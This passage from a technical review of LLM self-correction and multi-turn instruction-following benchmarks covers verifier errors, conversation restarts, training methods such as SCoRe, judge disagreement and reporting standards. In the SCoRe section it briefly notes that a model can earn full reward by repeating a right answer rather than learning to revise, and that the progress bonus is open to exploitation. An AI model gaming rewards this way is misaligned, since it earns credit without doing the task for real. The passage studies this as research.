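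The 93.7% on RealInstruct is probably too high. The model kept revising each answer until the verifier, GPT-4 Turbo, accepted it, and GPT-4 Turbo also judged the final answers.

A good verifier improves both rates. It identifies what the model needs to repair and prevents it from revising answers that already pass. But when an answer fails, the model still rewrites all of it, which can break requirements the answer already met. For the 72 comments, software could prompt the model for one new comment and insert it into the old list, leaving the other 71 unchanged.

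Repairing one part at a time also requires checking the whole, since a new comment of the right length might repeat an old one. In *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (2025), language models write parts of a plan separately, and programs check each part and then the merged plan, because parts that pass individually can still exceed the total budget.

### Letting a program do the counting

IFEval scores answers with programs, so the IFEval column also shows how much program checks help. With the benchmark's list of requirements, Mistral fixed 6% of its failed tasks when it judged its own answers, 20% when GPT-4 judged them, and 51% when the programs did. GPT-4 was a mediocre judge of these requirements, many of which involve counting or exact formats.

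Using the scorer as the verifier is less of a problem here than on RealInstruct, because someone who wants exactly seven words can run the same count the benchmark runs.

Even so, about half of the failures remained after eight revisions with nearly perfect feedback, perhaps because Mistral lacked the skill to fix them. Ferraz and colleagues also describe some IFEval requirements as unachievable.

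Meeting the requirements sometimes lowered an answer's overall quality. When a judge model compared the revised IFEval answers with the originals, it rated the original better in 31% of cases and the revision better in 20%. On RealInstruct it rated the revision better more often, 33% to 22%, perhaps because real users' requirements fit their requests better than IFEval's artificial ones do.

A current model with a code tool could count the words in its draft before answering. This would raise its round 1 score, because it could replace failed drafts before giving its first answer. Repeating the check after each revision would also raise its repair and retention rates. Mistral's results are only a rough guide to the size of the gain, since newer models write better drafts and can also count in their reasoning.

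A model with access to a tool may not use it well. Feng and colleagues found that coding agents skipped relevant checks. A loop that always runs the right program avoids this problem.

Checks can also show when no answer can meet every requirement. The system in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) keeps a running list of requirements and uses a solver, a program that works out whether conditions can all hold at once. It reports requirements that contradict each other separately from answers that break requirements that could all be met. In a correction loop, this would keep the user from spending 20 rounds on an impossible request.

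### Starting a new conversation

Repeating the requirements helps less than removing the failed attempts. In the split conversations Laban and colleagues tested, repeating all the earlier details in every message raised GPT-4o's score only from 59.1% to 65.3%. A single recap at the end helped more, but GPT-4o still did much better when it got the same details in a new conversation. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new chat with the result.

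Retracting a statement also works less well than deleting it. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested 14 model-dataset pairings on conversations that contained false claims. When the user retracted the claim, the model's normal behaviour returned in only two pairings. Deleting the history restored it in all 14, and replacing the history with a neutral summary restored it in 11.

Similar carry-over occurs in real conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code that used one method of grouping data and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting from the old code, which caused a bug. The paper reports problems of this kind in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's responses across 150 conversations. Most often, the model stuck to the content or style of an earlier reply although the user had corrected it or added details.

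*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) automates the restart with a method called AC3. A separate model reads only the user's messages and writes a complete description of the task. It then checks the earlier replies against this description and notes what they got right and wrong. If it finds a substantial problem, the software replaces the conversation with the description, a summary of what the replies got right and the user's latest message.

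The table shows how GPT-5.4 mini did on the split requests with different versions of the history.

| What the model sees | Database queries | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 56.1% | 83.0% |
| A faithful summary (one extra call per turn) | 53.3% | 79.0% |
| The user's messages without the replies | 69.2% | – |
| AC3's rebuilt prompt | 75.7% | 92.0% |

The summaries show that neither a shorter history nor extra computation explains the gain. A model told to preserve the content didn't flag an error in any of 340 summaries, so the wrong assumptions remained.

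Even the model that writes the task description can pick up those assumptions. In small trials on hard tasks, letting it see the earlier replies cut accuracy from 80% to 40% on mathematics and from 53% to 11% on programming. Both of the lower scores were worse than those from leaving the conversation unchanged. Telling the model to ignore the replies did not restore the lost accuracy.

Huang and colleagues got better results from summaries. When they replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, a judge model often preferred the new response to one based on the full history. The difference may arise because a single sentence has little room for faulty reasoning. They also measured preference in ordinary chats, where many messages don't depend on earlier replies, rather than correct answers to requests split across messages.

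*ERGO* (2025) restarts selectively, rebuilding the prompt only when the model's uncertainty jumps, and reports an average improvement of 56.6% over ordinary multi-turn conversation. In AC3's tests on hard programming tasks, ERGO scored 43.9% and AC3 64.4%, compared with 15.8% for the full conversation. Models had often failed those tasks with the full conversation, which exaggerates both gains.

Restarts fail when they remove information that the task requires. In a simulated telecom help desk, diagnostic test results appeared only in the assistant's side of the conversation. Removing that side reduced success to zero for all three models in the main comparison, and AC3's best version still scored 7 to 12 points below what the models scored with the full conversation.

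A correction round usually needs some of the history, because the model should keep the 71 good comments while it fixes the bad one. A sensible restart would contain every requirement, the latest answer and a short description of what is wrong with it. This would restore the requirements that Meeseeks feedback leaves out and remove all but one of the failed attempts. The description matters because Gumaan's small model repeated its errors more often when the software deleted all trace of them.

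Restarts mainly raise the repair rate. They could raise retention by restating requirements the model has already met, or lower it by discarding good work. The evidence comes from mathematics, code, database queries and ordinary chat, so it is unclear how much restarts would help with exact lengths or formats.

### Training a model to revise

Ordinary training can teach a model to give better first answers without teaching it to revise them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that this is hard to avoid. They wanted a model to improve its answer when told only that it might contain an error.

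Researchers first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of successful revisions, but the model learned to make few changes or none. When the examples also included correct answers that stayed correct, one version never turned a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. Training on a fixed set of mistakes also made the model better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting its own.

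Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on its own attempts, deals with the second problem but not the first. A model can earn full reward by getting the answer right and then repeating it. On the training problems, this works as well as learning to correct errors, and it is easier to learn. In the experiments, the first and second answers both improved, but the gap between them did not grow.

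Their method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be 1 if the first and second answers are right, and 0 otherwise. Stage one rewards only $s_2$, with a penalty that keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can't earn more by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to change it. Stage two rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress, which makes the reward for the second answer

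$$s_2 + \alpha\,(s_2 - s_1)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number, ideally above 1. With $\alpha = 2$, fixing a wrong answer earns 3, keeping a right one earns 1, and breaking a right one costs 2.

The next table shows results on mathematics problems and on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro for HumanEval. The repair and retention rates are calculated from the published shares of answers that changed.

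| Test | Model | First answer | Second answer | Repair rate | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | original | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 70.0% |
| Mathematics | SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 97.7% |
| Programming | original | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% | 90.9% |
| Programming | SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 31.9% | 94.3% |

On mathematics, most of the benefit to later rounds would come from retention. If the rates stayed constant, the two-state model would give a limit of 24% for the original model and 86% for SCoRe. Improving retention alone would raise the limit to 81%, and improving repair alone would raise it to 33%. These limits are extrapolations, because Kumar and colleagues trained and tested only one revision. On programming, the repair rate changed more than the retention rate, nearly doubling.

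Both stages contributed. On mathematics, scores rose from the first answer to the second by 4.4 points with the full method, 2.2 without stage one and 2.6 without the progress bonus. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the bonus gives a model a higher total reward for a wrong answer followed by a right one than for two right answers. There is little sign that the model exploited this, since its first answers improved on mathematics and fell by only 1.3 points on programming.

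### "Try again"

The problem of repeated answers returned with reasoning models, which developers often train with reinforcement learning on single answers. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that after such training, a small model gave the same wrong answer five times in a row on about 70% of the questions it failed.

Part of the reason is that this training concentrates probability on a few answers. If a model ignores the feedback and draws again from the same distribution $q$, the chance of repeating its answer satisfies

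$$\sum_y q(y)^2 \ge e^{-H(q)}$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of that distribution. At an entropy of 0.1, the model repeats itself at least 90% of the time. A model can escape this only by letting the earlier failures change what it writes next.

Liu and colleagues trained models on up to five attempts per question, with a message such as "try again" after each wrong answer. They gave smaller rewards for right answers that came later and penalized repeated answers. On the mathematics problems used for training, Qwen2.5 3B solved 52.3% within five attempts before any reinforcement learning, 79.7% after single-answer training and 88.5% after multi-round training.

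The benefit carried over to MMLU, a general knowledge exam, where the same three versions scored 75.2%, 66.8% and 85.2%. Training on single answers had lowered the model's score. MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model can raise its score just by not repeating an earlier answer, which makes the gains on mathematics better evidence of useful revision.

This method raised the repair rate and also improved first answers. The tests can't show whether it affects retention, because each question ended at the first right answer. Liu and colleagues tested models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general knowledge, but not on requirements such as length or format.

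Their finding may help explain why DeepSeek's reasoning-trained Llama made poorer use of corrections on RefineBench than the ordinary version did.

### Rewarding several requirements at once

Other researchers train instruction following directly with reinforcement learning. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) adds one to six requirements, usually three to five, to each training prompt, leaves out contradictory combinations, and uses programs to check the requirements and calculate the reward. Programs can't check tone or style, so *IFDECORATOR* (2025) has a language model write a checklist of yes/no questions for a requirement and tells the model to ignore all other requirements.

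A reward for several requirements can be all-or-nothing or give partial credit, and both have drawbacks. If a model meets each of five requirements 60% of the time, independently, only 8% of its responses earn an all-or-nothing reward, so it has little to learn from at first. With partial credit, a model that always misses the word count but meets the other four requirements still earns 80% of the reward, and it may stop improving there.

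This kind of training should mainly improve first answers, because the prompts contain a request and its requirements but no failed response to revise. It can still raise the level a model reaches after corrections if it teaches a missing skill, such as writing to an exact length, because the model can use that skill in every round.

SCoRe's progress bonus could also work for revisions with several requirements. It would need to compare the number of requirements met before and after each revision, because an all-or-nothing score would miss most of the changes.

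## How far can the scores be trusted?

Every result on correction, including the gains from these remedies, depends on a verifier, and one wrong verdict can affect several rounds.

### Wrong verdicts

Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier judges 1.6% of requirements wrongly, and that its errors are independent. A perfect response to a task with five requirements then gets five correct verdicts with probability $0.984^5 \approx 0.92$, so the benchmark wrongly fails it about 8% of the time. Most of this loss disappears in later rounds, because the model can return an equally good answer and a second independent check will probably pass it. But the model may instead damage the answer while trying to fix an error that isn't there.

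When a task ends at its first pass, as in Meeseeks, a false pass is never corrected. If each failing response has a 1.6% chance of passing by mistake, a model that never solves the task has a $1 - 0.984^{20} \approx 0.28$ chance of passing within 20 rounds. The score of a model that solves 80% of tasks and can't do the rest would rise to about 85.5% without the model solving anything more. Independent errors tend to lower the first score and raise the last one, which exaggerates the improvement.

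Many verifier errors recur on the same task. A program that counts words when the prompt asked for characters is wrong in every round. If a verifier rejects every right answer to 3% of the tasks, no model can score above 97%, and the curve has a false plateau. Running known good answers through the verifier would expose this. It also helps to check by hand the responses that passed late or never passed, because a random sample would consist mostly of easy cases.

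The 1.6% error rate in these sums matches the 98.4% accuracy reported for the checking procedure in Meeseeks. That accuracy is a single end-to-end figure measured on the benchmark's own dataset. We can't tell from it how the errors divide between false passes and false failures, or whether they recur, so the sums are not estimates of the error in Meeseeks scores.

Language models acting as judges can be much less accurate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, cites a test on mathematics problems in which a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Most judges lean towards accepting, but one reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

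Judges may also be least reliable on the tasks that take the most rounds. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had their large model choose between two revisions by the small model, only one of which fixed the planted error. The large model chose correctly in 87.7% of pairs when it could fix that error without feedback, but in only 72.2% when it needed feedback to do so. If the same pattern holds when a judge checks whether an answer meets a requirement, wrong verdicts will be most common in late rounds, where mainly hard tasks remain.

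Extracting the answer from a response can distort its score even when the checks are perfect. Vasileva asked models to put their answers between tags. When the tags were missing, her program scored the whole response, including any reasoning in it. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of responses, while 12 of the 15 models used them in at least 90%. A response that mixes reasoning with the answer can fail many requirements at once, so this may partly explain why Gemini's misses cluster so strongly. Scoring its tagged responses separately would show how large the effect is.

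Checking answers with programs wherever possible reduces the reliance on model judges. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, built a verifier that splits an instruction into requirements, writes code to check those that code can decide, and uses a language model for the rest. It did significantly better than plain model judges on 820 labelled examples. They created these examples because the existing test set LLMBar records only which of two answers is better, and the better answer may still break a requirement.

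### Changing the judge

To measure how much the choice of judge matters, Xu and colleagues had three judges score the same saved responses to the ComplexIF tasks that include requirements such as a persona or an audience. On average, the 14 models got 68.1% of tasks fully right according to Claude Opus 4.6, 64.3% according to GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% according to GPT-5.5. Each model's highest and lowest scores from the three judges differed by 5.0 to 8.7 points. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of at least 0.97 between any two judges.

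Scores from different judges can't be compared directly. The three judges' average scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 differ by only 1.8 points, so changing the judge could easily reverse their order.

The judges also disagreed about individual requirements more than the stable rankings suggest. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 93% to 95% of requirements, but each judge passed about 90% of requirements, so chance would produce about 85% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.53 and 0.64. Many of these disagreements cancel out over the thousands of verdicts in a single-turn benchmark, but each wrong verdict in a correction loop can end a task too early or send the model false feedback.

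Two judges that rank models the same way on saved responses may still rank them differently in a correction loop. A lenient judge ends tasks that a strict one would continue, and the two would send different feedback, so the later responses would also differ. Testing this would require running the whole loop with each judge and scoring both sets of final answers with a third verifier.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compares wrong verdicts with human explanations and identifies two common kinds of judging error. Some judges accept a response that meets only part of a requirement, which raises scores. Others add demands that the requirement doesn't contain, such as a particular wording, which lowers scores. In RefineBench, these added demands could make a model falsely appear to stop improving, because the feedback restates the checklist item and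 wouldn't include the judge's extra demand.

Using several judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. According to *Checking the Checkers*, nine frontier judges are worth only about two independent ones, because they make many of the same mistakes. In the study of rubric judges, the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks, but overlap that low can still be well above chance. If overlap means the share of all their errors that two judges have in common, independent judges that were each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by only about 5%.

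### Tasks that no answer can pass

A task with contradictory requirements stays unsolved in every round, so the failure looks like a limit on the model's ability. One of Vasileva's examples forbids the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". Such conflicts are very common when software combines requirements at random. Her compatibility checker rejected about 32% of combinations of four requirements and about 98% of combinations of twelve.

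The checker uses fixed rules about which requirements can go together and arithmetic on their numbers, so it doesn't depend on what any model can solve. But it changes the mix of requirements, because types that conflict with many others rarely remain in long lists.

Vasileva also deliberately wrote 444 impossible tasks to see which requirement a model drops. Similar tasks could test the verifier in a correction loop. Since no answer can be right, every pass would be a verifier error, and the share of tasks that pass within 20 rounds would measure how much false passes inflate the final score.

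ComplexIF keeps a task only if a strong model succeeds within eight attempts. Solvability filters like this also remove most contradictory tasks, but they rely on the verifier to judge success. With a false-pass rate of 1.6% per response, an impossible task would pass at least once in eight attempts about 12% of the time.

Filtering can also favour the model used to do it. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 tasks, and both solve 40 of the same ones. If the first model is used for filtering, only the 60 tasks it solves remain. The first model then scores 100% and the second 67%, although they scored the same on the original set. Real models solve some tasks only some of the time, so the bias is usually smaller than this.

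GPT-5.4, which is not among the 14 tested models, filtered most of the program-checked tasks in ComplexIF. Claude Opus 4.6 filtered the other 235, and almost every model scored higher on these, by up to 12 points. The risk of bias is greater for the tasks with personas and audiences, because Opus 4.6 wrote and filtered all of them, was one of the three judges and came first. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro was 6.0 points when it judged itself, 3.2 with GPT-OSS 120B as judge and 1.6 with GPT-5.5. It led with every judge, so favouring itself as a judge can't explain the whole lead. Filtering the same pool of tasks with several models would show how much of the remaining lead comes from the filter.

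Removing every task that the tested models fail would be a mistake, because other models may pass it. One ComplexIF requirement asks for a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve models failed it in all 369 of their combined attempts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4 of 31 tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2 of 31.

A solvable task can later become unsolvable. After Xu and colleagues updated their checking programs, the saved answers that had shown three of the tasks to be solvable no longer passed. In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues wrote reference solutions for 55 programming tasks, but some failed the tasks' requirements, sometimes because a task needed a dataset that was no longer public and sometimes because the judge rejected correct output.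 Stronger judges made the same kind of mistake. Either problem would cause failures in every round, whatever the tested model did.

For Meeseeks, Wang and colleagues had human annotators check the data for inconsistencies and logical errors. They gave the annotators no specialised instructions because they considered the work straightforward. Publishing one passing answer for each task would let others confirm that the tasks are solvable, and confirm this again whenever the verifier changes.

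### Extra rounds are extra attempts

A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$ probability of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. A correction loop that stops at the first passing answer can therefore show a large improvement even if the feedback has no effect. The fair comparison is to have the model write the same number of answers from the original prompt and count the task as solved if any of them passes.

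Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, ran a similar comparison with 13 open models. A "student" model had up to ten attempts at a problem and stopped once it answered correctly. After each failure, it tried again with no feedback, with feedback it had written itself, or with feedback from a "teacher" model. The table shows the average gain between the first and tenth attempts, in percentage points.

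| Task | Trying again | Own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Competitive programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Language puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Trying again without feedback produced 43% to 56% of the gain that students made with the best teacher. Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher separately for each student, which makes feedback look somewhat better than it would with a teacher chosen in advance. The student also had its earlier work as input when it tried again, so retrying isn't quite the same as fresh sampling.

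In the same study, the gains depended far more on the student model than on the teacher, so a correction score does seem to measure something about the tested model. The choice of teacher still made a considerable difference for some students.

Fresh attempts without feedback don't always help much. In *VIKI-R* (2025), which tested planning for teams of robots, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 18.4% to only 18.7% with six independent attempts, but to 22.3% with feedback between attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, so almost all of the small improvement came from feedback. Extra attempts may have added little because the models wrote nearly the same plan each time. The gain from repetition has to be measured for each model and task.

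There is less evidence on instruction following itself. Vasileva tested self-correction and taking the best of five attempts, and each let models handle only one or two more requirements before success collapsed. RefineBench's self-refinement results partly control for extra attempts, but a model revising one answer explores less than one making five fresh attempts. None of the published Meeseeks scores discussed here includes a baseline of fresh attempts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement across rounds comes from the feedback.

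### Feedback from real users

Real users give less complete feedback than benchmarks do, and they may give up long before round 20. Most research on this difference compares real users with language models that simulate users, rather than with feedback templates.

Simulated users tend to be easier to deal with than human ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that customer-service agents succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human users and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulators gave all the relevant information at the start, stayed cooperative when the agent made mistakes and never showed real frustration. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2% of simulated users' messages contained polite expressions such as "please" or "thank you", compared with 19.9% for real users. Telling the simulator to be less polite reduced some of the differences. *Quantifying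 the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes another approach, training simulators on human conversations.

Real users also dispute correct answers. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated, and compared the user's real reply with a simulated one. After a challenge, real users who replied disputed 19% of the assistant's correct positions and 24% of its incorrect ones. One GPT-based simulator disputed 21% and 49%, respectively.

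The simulator therefore behaved more like a benchmark's verifier, objecting mainly when something was wrong. Real users objected to only about a quarter of incorrect positions, and to correct ones almost as often. They would probably judge a word count more accurately, since anyone can check one. Simulators also differ from one another. Real users pushed back more after a challenge than after an endorsement. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude-based ones came close to this pattern, but the first simulator showed no such difference.

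Both kinds of human error could make real results worse than benchmark scores. If a user misses an error, the model lacks the information it needs to fix it. A mistaken complaint tests whether the model keeps a correct answer, which Meeseeks doesn't measure. Researchers could repeat a sample of tasks with feedback that omits some failures or wrongly reports a met requirement as failed, and then compare the results with those from a small group of real users. People can also give an example or drop a requirement that turns out to matter little, which a template can't do, so real results won't always be worse.

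### What to publish with a score

A reader needs the following to interpret a correction-loop score:

- The dataset version and language. Meituan LongCat has temporarily removed earlier versions of Meeseeks from its repository, which makes older scores hard to reproduce.
- The number of rounds, the score after each one and the rule for ending a task. Someone who would give up after two corrections needs the round 3 score, not the round 20 score.
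- The scoring rule, including how it treats empty responses. Xu and colleagues count them as failures, and 246 of the 249 empty responses to their program-checked tasks came from commercial models, some of whose providers block certain prompts.
- The verifier, with the exact models used for extraction and judging, its error rates on hand-checked responses and its verdicts on known good answers.
- The tested model's settings. When Qwen3.5 9B reasoned with its most likely next word chosen every time, it used up its token limit on 72.9% of ComplexIF's program-checked tasks. With the recommended settings, this fell to 2.1%.
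- The result for each task and requirement in every round, which shows repairs and regressions separately. The Meeseeks software already saves detailed results by round, so publishing them would require no new runs.
- The score from the same number of fresh attempts.
- The uncertainty of the score and of any difference between models.

On a benchmark with 700 tasks, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Comparing two models task by task is more precise than comparing their totals. Suppose one model solves 560 tasks and another solves 540, a difference of 2.9 points. From the totals alone, the margin of error on that difference is about 4.3 points, so the difference could be due to chance. If the first model solved 40 tasks that the second didn't, and the second solved 20 that the first didn't, the margin shrinks to about 2.2 points, and the first model is probably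 better on tasks of this kind.

These margins reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Repeated runs would show how much the score varies by chance on the same tasks, and a second judge would show how much it depends on the choice of judge. In ComplexIF, changing the judge moved scores by about 7 points on average, more than twice the 3-point margin in this example.
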